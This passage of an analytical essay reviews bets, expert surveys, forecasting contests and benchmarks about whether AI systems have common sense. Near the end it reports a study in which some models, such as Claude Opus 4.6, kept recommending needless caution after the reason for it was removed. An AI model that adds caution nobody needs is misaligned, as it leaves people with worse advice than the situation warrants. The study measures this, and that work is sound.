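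In September 2022, three months later, he announced that he had won, using pictures from Google's Imagen. Google didn't allow pictures of people, so he had used robots instead. Readers disputed the substitution and whether the pictures got the details right, and he withdrew the claim. In 2025 he claimed victory again with pictures from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which met the original terms before the deadline.

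Alexander won the bet, but the result only partly supports his explanation. He had expected a program that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different" within a year or two. The winning program took nearly three years and produced images differently from DALL-E 2. One correct picture in ten also shows that a program can put a scene together, but is little evidence that it does so reliably. Vitor's forecast did worse, unless he would say that GPT-4o has a world model or that AI is solved.

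### Whether the kind of error persists

In *What does it mean when an AI fails*, Marcus conceded most of Alexander's facts and agreed that newer models were more likely to answer any given question correctly. But he saw "zero qualitative change", because he and Davis could still easily make them fail with new questions about physical, social and causal reasoning. Davis had just asked GPT-3 when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, adding the popular instruction to think step by step. GPT-3 answered that the burial would take a few hours and the birth of a new cow nine months.

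Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find "lots of examples" of such failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4, assuming it had basically the same design and more data. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. The bet would have been a poor test anyway. If a model made such an error on only one prompt in a hundred, two people who tried 300 prompts in a day would find at least one error with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. A tired adult would probably also make at least one such error if asked that many questions.

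The psychologist Steven Pinker defended the tests on other grounds, as scientific probes of whether human language works the way GPT-3 does. He didn't think Marcus and Davis's argument had to depend on any fixed list. As further evidence that human language doesn't work that way, he pointed out that GPT-3 trained on about half a trillion words, or roughly 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children become fairly good at language in three years. A machine can also match people by working differently, as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings, so even a future model that made no mistakes wouldn't show that minds are language models.

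That is a sound defence of the tests as psychology, and it explains why the questions may keep changing. But it can't protect the forecast. Marcus had also said that language models without symbolic components are inherently weak at understanding the world, and "If that ever changes, I can retire." This is a claim about what a kind of machine will do, and it needs a resolution criterion like any other. A fair one might look like this:

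- Somebody who has not seen any model's answers writes new questions under fixed headings, such as the physical, biological and social reasoning of the 2020 article.
- Each question comes in several wordings, and every answer counts.
- Ordinary adults answer the same questions under the same conditions.
- The claim fails if a language model without symbolic components makes no more errors than the adults under every heading, and rewording doesn't hurt it more than it hurts them.

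Researchers have since run systematic tests of altered questions, which come much closer to this than a hand-picked list does. The condition about symbolic components could still make the claim hard to judge, because Marcus exempted hybrids and many current chatbots can run computer code or use a calculator. If he counts those chatbots as hybrids, their successes don't refute him. They might even support him, but only if the code is why the chatbots correctly answer questions about cows and dining tables.

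### The offers to Musk and Brundage

In 2022, after Elon Musk said he would be surprised if human-level AI had not arrived by 2029, Marcus proposed a bet with a list that he and Davis had drawn up. It said that in 2029 AI would be unable to:

1. watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives
2. read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters, beyond the literal text
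3. work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
4. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description
5. convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a symbolic form that a computer can check

Musk would win if machines could do at least three of the tasks. On 3 June, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) raised the stake to $500,000 in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Musk did not take the bet.

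The first two items, on a film and a novel, test common sense fairly directly. A viewer has to work out why a character lies or what somebody has just realised, and films seldom explain this. Both tests need a new work, because a model could repeat what reviewers wrote about an old one. The offer left open how many wrong answers "reliably" permits. Musk could win the bet even if machines failed both tests, as long as they succeeded at cooking, code and proofs, and he could lose it even if they passed both.

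*Where will AI be at the end of 2027* sets out a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI systems can perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The bet has a panel of judges, whereas Marcus graded his predictions for 2024 himself. If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage needs to be about 91 percent sure of winning to expect to break even.

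The list again includes a film and a novel, now explicitly new ones that the system has not read about. It also includes producing Pulitzer-worthy books, Oscar-worthy screenplays and Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries, all with little or no human help. Failing at those three would be enough for Marcus to win, even if machines understood every film and novel perfectly. The bet as a whole is therefore a poor measure of common sense, although the judges' verdicts on the film and the novel could be a good one.

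Forecasters drew much the same distinction. In early 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put Marcus's chance of winning at 83 percent. The page also showed a 99 percent chance that before 2030 an AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it. Marcus also predicted, as recorded in *2025 in AI predictions*, that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. In late 2026 the bet with Brundage still had more than a year to run.

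## What surveys and forecasting contests expected

People remember the experts who made bold claims, so Hinton and Marcus may be a poor guide to what their field expected. A survey puts the same questions to hundreds of researchers, including many whom journalists would not interview. If it asks for dates and probabilities, anyone can check the answers later.

### The 2016 survey and its repeat

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. The survey ran in May and June 2016, a year after Hinton's interview. Of the 1,634 researchers invited, 352 (21 percent) replied. The invitation did not mention the topic, so that people with strong views on the future of AI would have no special reason to answer. Most respondents worked at universities.

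The researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems. Nobody saw the full list. Each milestone went to a random subset, so the forecasts about language come from between 31 and 47 people each, not from 352. None of the milestones is common sense as such, or an open-ended conversation. These six come closest:

- **Factoid questions:** answer any "easily Googleable" question, such as how many species of lizard live in Great Britain, better than an expert with internet access, using answers found on the internet.
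- **Open-ended factual questions:** do the same for questions such as what it means if the lights dim when you turn on the microwave.
- **Questions with no definite answer:** give good answers to questions such as how safe it is to see a chiropractor.
- **History essay:** write an essay for a high-school class that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors.
- **Translation:** translate most types of text, in most popular languages, about as well as someone who is fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation.
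- **Telephone banking:** serve customers as well as human operators do, including with one-off requests, and without annoying them more.

In the summer of 2022 AI Impacts, the research group where Grace worked, repeated the survey with almost identical questions. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that the group contacted about 4,271 authors from the same two conferences and that 738, or 17 percent, responded. Only about 6 percent of the respondents had also taken part in 2016.

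### Six forecasts about language

Alexander graded both panels in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023). The table gives his median years and verdicts, along with the medians Grace and colleagues published for 2016.

| Milestone | 2016 panel (published) | 2016 panel (Alexander) | 2022 panel (Alexander) | Achieved (Alexander) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoid questions | 2023 | 2021 | 2026.5 | 2022 |
| Open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
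| Questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| History essay | 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Translation | 2024 | 2023 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Telephone banking | 2024 | 2022 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

The two columns for 2016 differ because the survey used two forms of question. Some researchers named the year by which a milestone had a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of happening. Others gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 or 50 years. The second form tends to produce later dates. Grace and colleagues averaged the two, while Alexander seems to have used only the first.

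The choice of median affects how accurate the 2016 panel looks. Alexander called its accuracy "mind-boggling", and his best example was the history essay, which by his median the panel expected in 2023, exactly when he thought a machine first managed it. The published median was 2026. For the four milestones he counted as achieved, the published medians were 1, 4, 4 and 3 years too late, an average of three years. With Alexander's medians, the errors are −1, 4, 4 and 0 years, and the average is under two years.

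The 2022 panel did worse by either measure, although it answered six years after the first panel, when GPT-3 had been public for two years. Its errors on the same four milestones were 4.5, 5, 10 and 2 years, an average of 5.4.

### Eight surprises out of nine

Across all 32 milestones, Alexander found no consistent bias in the 2016 panel's forecasts. He counted six milestones that came earlier than forecast and six that came later. (His table appears to contain at least seven late ones, but the counts are still roughly balanced.) Only one result fell outside the panel's stated range. The researchers had been 90 percent sure that a machine would beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds by then, but none had.

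For the 2022 panel, he found nine milestones that came early and none that came on time or late. The panel had given eight of the nine less than a 10 percent chance of arriving so soon. He describes those eight as falling outside the 90% interval, but the panel was asked for the dates with a 10 percent and a 90 percent chance, and the range between those is an 80% interval.

The count of nine early milestones and none late partly reflects when Alexander was writing. The earliest median in the 2022 survey was 2024, and he was writing in 2023, so he could not have found a late milestone even if the panel had been far too optimistic. A fairer comparison uses all 32 milestones. If the panel's 10 percent dates had been well judged, about three of the 32 should ever have arrived before them, but eight had done so within about a year of the survey. The eight are not independent, though, since one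 program accounts for several of them.

That program was ChatGPT, which appeared less than four months after the survey closed. Alexander's judges ruled that it met five of the milestones, including all three kinds of question answering. The panel had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

Three of the nine had already happened when the survey went out. For example, a program called Pluribus beat leading professionals at poker in 2019, but the 2022 panel gave 2027 as the date when a machine would play "well enough to win the World Series of Poker". The researchers may not have followed computer poker, or they may have taken the question literally and imagined a tournament with thousands of entrants, which Pluribus never played. In the second case, some of the apparent error arises because the researchers and the judges read the question differently.

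The panel also predicted the order of the milestones poorly. Alexander put the correlation between the predicted and actual orders at 0.1 to 0.2, barely better than a random order.

### How firm the grading is

Alexander called the grading "hard and subjective". He mentions three judges but doesn't name them or give their reasons, and his tables are inconsistent. One lists speech transcription and making a video from a new angle as achieved, while another lists both as still to come.

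ChatGPT's passes are the most contestable. At release, it could not search the web and often made things up. The factoid milestone requires a system to find its answers on the internet and to beat an expert on *any* such question, so a strict judge would have failed ChatGPT. If that judge dated all three question milestones to 2025, when chatbots with web search were common, and left the essay milestone at 2023, the published forecasts from 2016 would be less than a year too late on average, and those from 2022 about three years too late. The first panel's record on language could therefore be fair or very good, depending on the judge, but the second panel looks too pessimistic even under strict marking.

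The wording also pushes some dates earlier, because the surveys asked when a task would be feasible. In the 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year, should it choose to. A milestone can therefore be met before anybody demonstrates it. Since ChatGPT grew out of GPT-3, there is a good case for dating some of its milestones to 2021.

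The grades need revising as of late 2026. The leading chatbots can now search the web, so the complaint about web access no longer applies. AI has probably met the translation milestone too, because the standard is only to match a bilingual person with no training as a translator. If a judge decided this happened in 2024, the published forecast from 2016 would be exactly right and the one from 2022 would be three years too late.

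The telephone banking milestone is harder to judge, because the criterion depends on how annoyed customers get and because a bank might keep its human operators for legal reasons long after a machine could replace them. If the milestone is still unmet, it is the only one of the six for which the 2016 panel's forecast was clearly too optimistic. The 2022 panel's forecast date has not yet passed.

### Two questions with nearly the same meaning

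Survey respondents also forecast when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Such a machine would need many skills besides common sense and conversation, including surgery and plumbing, so a respondent who expects it in 2060 may expect common sense decades earlier.

Other respondents estimated when all *occupations* could be fully automated, with machines again doing the work better and more cheaply. The two questions seem to describe almost the same event. In 2016, respondents to the first question gave a 50 percent chance within 45 years, while respondents to the second gave a 50 percent chance within 122 years.

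Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap, which appeared again in 2022 and 2023, but they suggest several possible causes. Respondents considered particular jobs such as surgeon and truck driver before answering the question about all occupations, and thinking through examples may have made automation seem further off. Some may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as involving physical work. Others may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although they were instructed to ignore adoption.

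The form of the question also has a large effect. In 2023, researchers who were asked when high-level machine intelligence would reach a given probability put even odds at 17 years ahead, while those who were asked how probable it was by a given year put even odds at 34 years ahead. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so the published figure combines both sets of answers.

A lower bar also leads to earlier forecasts. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) reports an earlier survey in which a machine only had to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median year given for a 50% chance of this was 2040, and the mean was 2081. The mean was later because answers could run as far as the year 5000, and a few very late ones raise an average.

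Experts disagreed about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. In the 2016 survey, respondents who had gone to university in Asia expected it in 30 years, while those who had gone to university in North America expected it in 74. Neither a respondent's citation count nor the length of their career predicted their answer.

Alexander's explanation is that many respondents made up an answer on the spot. A researcher who has spent years improving how robot arms assemble cars may never have thought about when machines will do everything, and so may have no settled opinion. This explanation fits the effects of wording well but fits the milestones less well, since a machine learning researcher ought to have some idea how far off good translation is.

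### Platt's law

Charles Platt observed that forecasts of transformative AI tend to put it about 30 years away, whenever they are made. Alexander calls this Platt's law and thinks forecasters may have a similar habit over shorter periods. Answering "30 years" suggests that a problem is hard but not impossible, and the forecaster will probably have retired by then. For a smaller problem, "six years" may also suggest that it is hard but possible. Someone who always answers "six years" will predict 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. If the event happens in 2023, the first prediction looks brilliant and the second foolish, though the forecaster put no more thought into one than the other.

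Repeating the survey makes the habit measurable. If nothing surprising happens between two surveys, a well-informed panel should give the same calendar year both times, a shift of zero. A panel that follows Platt's law should move its date by the six years that have passed. The median shift across the 32 milestones was three years, halfway between the two. (The mean was only about one year, but three milestones that moved 14 to 29 years closer pull it down.)

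Among the language milestones, answering questions with no definite answer is the clearest case of a forecast date that receded as time passed. The 2016 panel expected machines to do this in ten years, and the new panel in 2022 also said ten years, which moved the expected date from 2026 to 2032. The expected date for open-ended factual questions moved by only one year, which is close to what a well-informed panel would predict if it had learned nothing new.

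The panels could have learned from GPT-2 and GPT-3, which came out between the surveys and were better at language than most people had expected. That should have moved their forecast dates closer. The dates moved three years later instead, and on this reasoning the shift is worse than it looks. Sampling error may explain part of it, given how few people answered each question.

### The surveys after ChatGPT

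AI Impacts ran the survey again in October 2023, surveying authors from six publication venues instead of two and paying participants $50. The fourth round, from December 2024, came out in September 2026. Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives that round's main results.

| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Even odds of machines doing all tasks | Years ahead | Even odds of automating all occupations |
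|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

AI Impacts first reported 2059 for the 2022 survey and later corrected its analysis. The forecasts did not follow Platt's law. The date for all tasks hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, as expected if the panel saw no reason to change its mind, and then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

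The shorter-term forecasts changed much less. In 2023, 21 of the 32 milestones moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year earlier. It is odd that researchers moved their forecast for machines doing everything 13 years earlier, but their forecasts for machines doing particular things only one year earlier. Part of the difference is unavoidable, because a date five years away can't move 13 years closer, but that doesn't explain why a third of the milestones moved later.

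The later surveys probably underrepresent researchers at AI companies, both among the people contacted and among those who responded. In 2023, industry researchers were only 61 percent as likely to respond as the average researcher contacted. According to Portfolio, the survey's organisers think that staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented in the 2024 round, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its names. The surveys therefore tend to leave out the people most likely to know what the next system can do. This may be one reason the 2022 panel did not foresee ChatGPT, although OpenAI's own staff might not have foreseen it either.

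AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method by explaining that the group writes to every author it can reach, doesn't reveal the topic in the invitation, and has test respondents think aloud to find questions that people misread. Those steps reduce bias in who answers, but they don't make the respondents more knowledgeable.

### What language researchers thought their colleagues believed

In a different survey from 2022, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Julian Michael, Ari Holtzman and colleagues asked 480 people who worked on natural language processing, the field that builds programs to handle human language, whether they agreed with a series of statements. One statement, which directly addressed the dispute over scaling, was that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Fifty-one percent agreed with this statement,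 which is close to what Bender and Koller had denied two years before.

The respondents also guessed how many of their colleagues would agree. Another statement was that scaling up existing techniques, with the resources that might exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Respondents expected 47 percent to agree, but only 17 percent did.

In 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, most language specialists rejected the strong claim for scaling but believed that nearly half their colleagues accepted it. Critics of scaling who thought most of their field disagreed with them were wrong. The result is also a reason not to judge a field's opinion by its loudest members. It doesn't show who was right about scaling, because the statement in the survey sets no deadline before the end of the century.

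### Contests with a score at the end

Forecasting contests avoid most arguments about grading because forecasters predict a score that can be checked later. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest to predict the best score that any system would have achieved on each of several benchmarks by the end of June in each of the coming years. One benchmark was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law.

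Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) compares the forecasts with the results for June 2022. The forecasters had expected about 57 percent on MMLU, and the best system scored 67.5. On a benchmark of competition mathematics they expected about 13 percent, and the result was 50. Both forecasts underestimated progress, as did those of the 2022 panel, which was filling in its questionnaires at about that time. However, MMLU mostly tests what people learn at school and university, so the miss on it is weak evidence about forecasts of common sense.

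A more relevant question on Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast events and earn points for accuracy, is when somebody will announce a "weakly general AI". To qualify, a single system must pass a Turing test, solve Winograd schemas, do well on the SAT (an American university entrance exam), play a video game and be able to explain its choices to the judges.

According to Alexander, Metaculus's combined forecast began at 2055, dropped to 2033 after GPT-3, and then climbed most of the way back for no clear reason. Around April 2022 it fell sharply again. Commenters credited PaLM, a Google language model that showed scaling was still working. Gato, a DeepMind system that could chat, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm, followed in May. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then made little difference to the forecast. In July 2026, the forecast shown in Metaculus's list of questions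 was August 2028.

The forecasters' date moved by 27 years in about six years, so their first estimate was probably not careful. They did react to the right kind of evidence, and in 2022 they did so months before ChatGPT made its importance obvious to everyone else. Researchers surveyed that same summer barely changed their date for machines that can do everything.

The question has a drawback as a measure of common sense, because it resolves positively only when one system passes every test. The Winograd schemas stopped being much of an obstacle years ago. The outcome may now depend less on ability than on whether anyone puts one system through all the tests. One of the site's top 100 forecasters wrote in 2022 that he worried more about this than about whether an AI could pass them.

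### Experts and practised forecasters

The surveyed researchers know a lot about AI but may have no particular skill at forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock gave the name "superforecasters" to people who have repeatedly predicted events well, often outside their own subjects. These people may not know much about AI.

Metaculus's record suggests that AI is difficult for good forecasters too. Vasco Grilo, whose figures Alexander quotes, compared the site's forecasts on 1,373 yes-or-no questions with a simple formula that estimates how likely an event is from how often it has happened before. The site's forecasts beat the formula by 1.25 points over all questions but by only 0.88 on the 56 about AI. The advantage on AI questions was therefore about 70 percent of the overall advantage, not about half, as Alexander describes it. The AI questions may also have been harder than the rest.

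The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, now puts the same questions to experts, superforecasters and the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives results from April and May 2026. One question concerned software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. These were the groups' median years for an AI model to succeed at such tasks 80 percent of the time:

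| Group | Median year |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 |
| Experts | 2030 |
| Public | 2037 |

The three groups hardly differed on a question about the near future. When the survey began, the longest tasks that a model could complete 80 percent of the time took a person about an hour and a half. The median forecast for the end of 2026, eight months ahead, was 3.5 hours among superforecasters, 3.4 among experts and 3 among the public. Experts differed much more from the other groups in their forecasts for a decade ahead, which nobody can check yet.

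The institute also asked about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among those who assumed that it would arrive before 2100, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. This three-year gap is small compared with the disagreement among experts. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in the institute's 2025 panel, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems (famous open questions in mathematics) by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30 percent or less.

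A forecasting exercise for 2025 offers a small test of whether people who expect rapid AI progress forecast better than people who expect slow progress. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecast was about right on benchmarks but too low on AI companies' revenue. The participants leaned towards rapid progress, with a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that those who expected such AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. Forecasters who agree about next year's benchmark scores can still disagree by decades about what those scores will lead to.

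## Whether current systems have common sense

People who accept the same test scores also disagree about what they already show. By 2020 the best systems answered Winograd schemas about as well as people, and by late 2026 they roughly matched people on a harder set of everyday trick questions. Whether this amounts to common sense depends on which of two meanings of the term is intended.

On the lenient reading, a system has common sense if it correctly answers most ordinary questions about objects, people and events. The strict reading also requires that its mistakes be no more frequent or strange than an ordinary adult's. Trying to pay with a photograph of a banknote, for example, is a stranger mistake than forgetting that a shop closes early on Sundays. Hinton's forecast is easier to defend on the lenient reading. Marcus and Davis have mostly argued from strange errors, so their case depends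 on the strict reading.

### From 58 to 90 percent in three years

Levesque thought his schemas would be a better test than Turing's because they were easy to mark and hard to cheat on. His first paper contained 18 of them. Kocijan and colleagues recount that Davis wrote most of the others over a month, at about three an hour. The standard collection has 273 sentences.

In the only contest, held in 2016, six programs attempted 60 pronoun puzzles from published texts as a qualifying round for the schemas. The best program scored 58 percent. Most entrants had given their programs only the facts needed for the examples already in print, so the programs did no better than chance on new ones. This illustrated Bar-Hillel's objection on a small scale, because each new sentence depended on a fact the programs had not been given.

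Language models then improved very quickly on the 273 sentences. BERT and RoBERTa, in the table below, are smaller models from before GPT-3 that learned by filling in missing words.

| Date | Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | BERT, with extra training on pronoun puzzles | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, with extra training on a much larger set of puzzles | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, without such training | 88.3% |
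| – | People, on 143 of the sentences | 92.1% |

Some researchers had predicted both the success and the disappointment. In February 2011 Hofstadter warned Davis by email that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved the schemas without any understanding. Two months later Ed Hovy, another language researcher, said that a smart graduate student could probably solve the challenge, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

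Hofstadter correctly predicted that machines would solve the schemas. He was less accurate about how, because he expected engineers to find tricks for this one narrow task, whereas GPT-3 was a general system whose developers had not designed it to resolve pronouns.

### What the schemas measured

Kocijan and colleagues accept the scores but deny that the scores show common sense. They argue partly that some questions are flawed. In one schema, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs far more often than trees, so word association gives the answer. An earlier study found 37 such sentences among the 273. These are too few to explain the scores, because a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would average 57 percent.

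Leaks are harder to rule out, because Davis had published the schemas on the web, so a model's training text could have included them. One widely used set of practice puzzles also overlapped heavily with the 273. Kocijan and colleagues cite experiments in which scores dropped significantly after researchers corrected for leaks, flawed sentences and lax marking. Those experiments covered systems with extra training on the task, so they don't show what GPT-3 had learned.

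Other researchers tested whether systems that solved a schema could also pick out the correct explanation for the answer. When Kocijan and colleagues were writing, the systems seemed unable to do this. The schemas also covered only part of common sense. For example, only one involved what one person knows about another person's beliefs.

This argument is strong for the systems of 2019, some of which could do little except resolve pronouns, but weaker for later language models. Kocijan and colleagues write that there is little evidence that such models can do commonsense reasoning "consistently well". As evidence of failures, they cite the GPT-3 prompts that Marcus and Davis had selected for difficulty. Requiring consistency also assumes the strict reading. Someone who holds the lenient reading could agree that the models are inconsistent and still think they had passed.

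### Filtering out the clues

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, tried to rescue the test by making it much bigger and removing clues that its writers hadn't noticed. They paid members of the public to write pairs of sentences and had three other people check each one, which left about 53,000 questions. A filter called AfLite then worked as follows:

1. The researchers trained RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions and used it to turn each of the other 47,000 into a vector.
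2. They trained 64 very simple classifiers, each on a random 10,000 of these vectors, to guess the right answer.
3. They scored each question by the share of classifiers that got it right, counting only classifiers that had not trained on it.
4. They threw out the 500 highest-scoring questions with a share of at least 75 percent, then repeated the process until fewer than 500 qualified.

One question that AfLite flagged was about a monkey that loved playing with the balls but ignored the blocks "because he found them exciting". A program can match "loved" with "exciting", since both are positive, without knowing anything about monkeys or toys. (One could reply that liking what excites you is itself a piece of common sense.)

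The filtered set had 12,282 questions. The best systems scored between 59.4 and 79.1 percent, depending on how much training data they received, while people scored 94 percent. This gap does not establish that the earlier successes had relied on superficial clues, because the filter removed questions whose answers were easy to predict from RoBERTa's own vectors, whether RoBERTa had used such a clue or understood the sentence. The remaining questions were bound to be harder for RoBERTa in either case. Marcus and Davis had the same problem when they dropped every prompt that AI Dungeon answered well.

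The gap closed anyway. *WinoWhat* (2025), a study that paraphrases WinoGrande's sentences, lists a 2021 score of 91.3 percent for a system with further training and a score of 87.5 percent for GPT-4 after it saw a few examples.

The new questions also had flaws. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56 percent of the filtered ones had lost their twin, and with it the protection against simple shortcuts. In one, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because something is square, but the sentence already describes the tablecloths as square. Kocijan and colleagues conclude that models beat WinoGrande "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". That may be true, but it can't be inferred from the scores, which could also mean that the models had learned common sense.

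### SimpleBench and its nine people

SimpleBench is a more recent attempt to find questions that are easy for people and hard for language models. The questions cover space, time, social situations and trick wording. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, there are 213 questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average over five attempts at every question. Guessing would score about 17 percent.

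| Who answered | Date of result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 2024 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (Google) | November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | 81.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | September 2026 | 86.6% |
| Nine people | – | 83.7% |

The last model score is the least certain. It comes from *SimpleBench* (2026), a record of the leaderboard on 8 September by the software company Tabbit, which marks it as unverified. The same record lists a version of GPT-6 Astra at 86.5 percent. In mid-November, the introduction on the project's own page, SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, still listed Claude Fable as the top model and reported that people beat every system tested. The page may have been out of date.

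The human score is too imprecise to show whether people or the models are ahead. It comes from 225 answers, 25 from each of nine people, so it has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, even before allowing for differences between people. Both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 fall within that margin. The models are also told to "always pick the most realistic answer", which is a useful hint on trick questions.

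SimpleBench is good evidence for the lenient reading. In two years, the best score rose from half the human level to about the human level on questions its designers had chosen to be hard for machines. The benchmark supports only part of the strict reading, because two test-takers can get the same number of questions wrong but make very different mistakes.

### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 a Mastodon user told ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. All four chatbots recommended walking, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), even though he would then arrive without the car.

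Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to 53 models for Opper, a company that sells access to them. Each had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single attempt, 11 correctly chose "drive". When he asked each model ten more times, only five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three of Google's Gemini models. Thirty-three were wrong all ten times.

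GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, but the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right. Wunderlich used each provider's default settings, so the drop may come from a setting, such as how long the model reasons before it answers, rather than a loss of ability.

A single right answer proves little. Perplexity's Sonar correctly answered "drive" on the first attempt, but its reason was that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the next ten attempts it gave much the same argument and answered "walk" every time.

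A polling company put the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5 percent correctly chose "drive", fewer than one might expect but a better result than 46 of the 53 models achieved. Some people may not have read the question properly. The result would have been the same if 57 percent had chosen at random and everyone else had answered correctly. The comparison with the models is also slightly misleading, because 71.5 percent is the share of people who were right when asked once, while GPT-5's seven out of ten is how often one model was right when asked repeatedly.

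The wording around the question can affect the answer more than the choice of model does. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the question with the car wash 100 metres away. Given only instructions to reason in a structured way, the model was right in 20 of 20 trials, and then in 100 of 100. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt of the kind companies use in their products, it was right in none of 20 trials with one version of the prompt and six of 20 with another.

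Like LeCun's example of the table, the question has since become too well known to be much use for retests.

### Removing the reason to drive

A model could also get the car wash question right by always recommending the car. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with two versions of each question. For example, someone who wants a car wash has to drive, but someone who only wants to buy a gift card there can walk. If a model recommends driving in both versions, its correct answer to the first doesn't show that it took into account where the car needs to be.

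They wrote 100 such pairs about everyday choices, usually changing only a word or two. In one pair, replacing a couch with a lamp removes the obstacle to carrying it. At least four out of five people had to agree on the right answer to each version before any model saw it. The researchers then asked ten models each question seven times and subtracted the rate of needless caution from the rate of correct caution. A model that always drives would score 100 − 100 = 0, and a perfect one 100 − 0 = 100. These are some of the results, with scores calculated before rounding:

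| | Cautious when necessary | Cautious when unnecessary | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |

Claude Opus 4.6, one of the five models that always passed Wunderlich's test, was never wrong when caution was necessary. But in 19 of the 100 pairs, it usually stayed cautious even when the reason for caution was gone. It therefore ranked fourth on this benchmark, though it would have ranked first on an ordinary one.

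DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025, before Hinton's deadline of May 2025 and more than a year before the researchers published these questions, though they may have tested a later update. R1 came within three points of the human raters. This is some of the best evidence that a system met the lenient reading in time, although every question offered only two options. The human score is probably too high, because the same people's ratings decided which questions to keep.

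The average also hides a weakness on questions about location. In a broader set of questions, 14 models were right 61.5 percent of the time when the solution required an object to be in the right place, as with the car, and at least 81 percent of the time on every other kind of hidden condition. R1 was right on only 57.8 percent of the location questions.

To see what was going wrong, Li and colleagues tested seven models whose internal probabilities they could read, varying the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Someone who understands the problem will say "drive" at every distance. Six of the models preferred walking at 100 metres and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and three kilometres. The need for the car made all seven more inclined to drive, but for these six a short distance outweighed it.

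### Knowing a fact and using it

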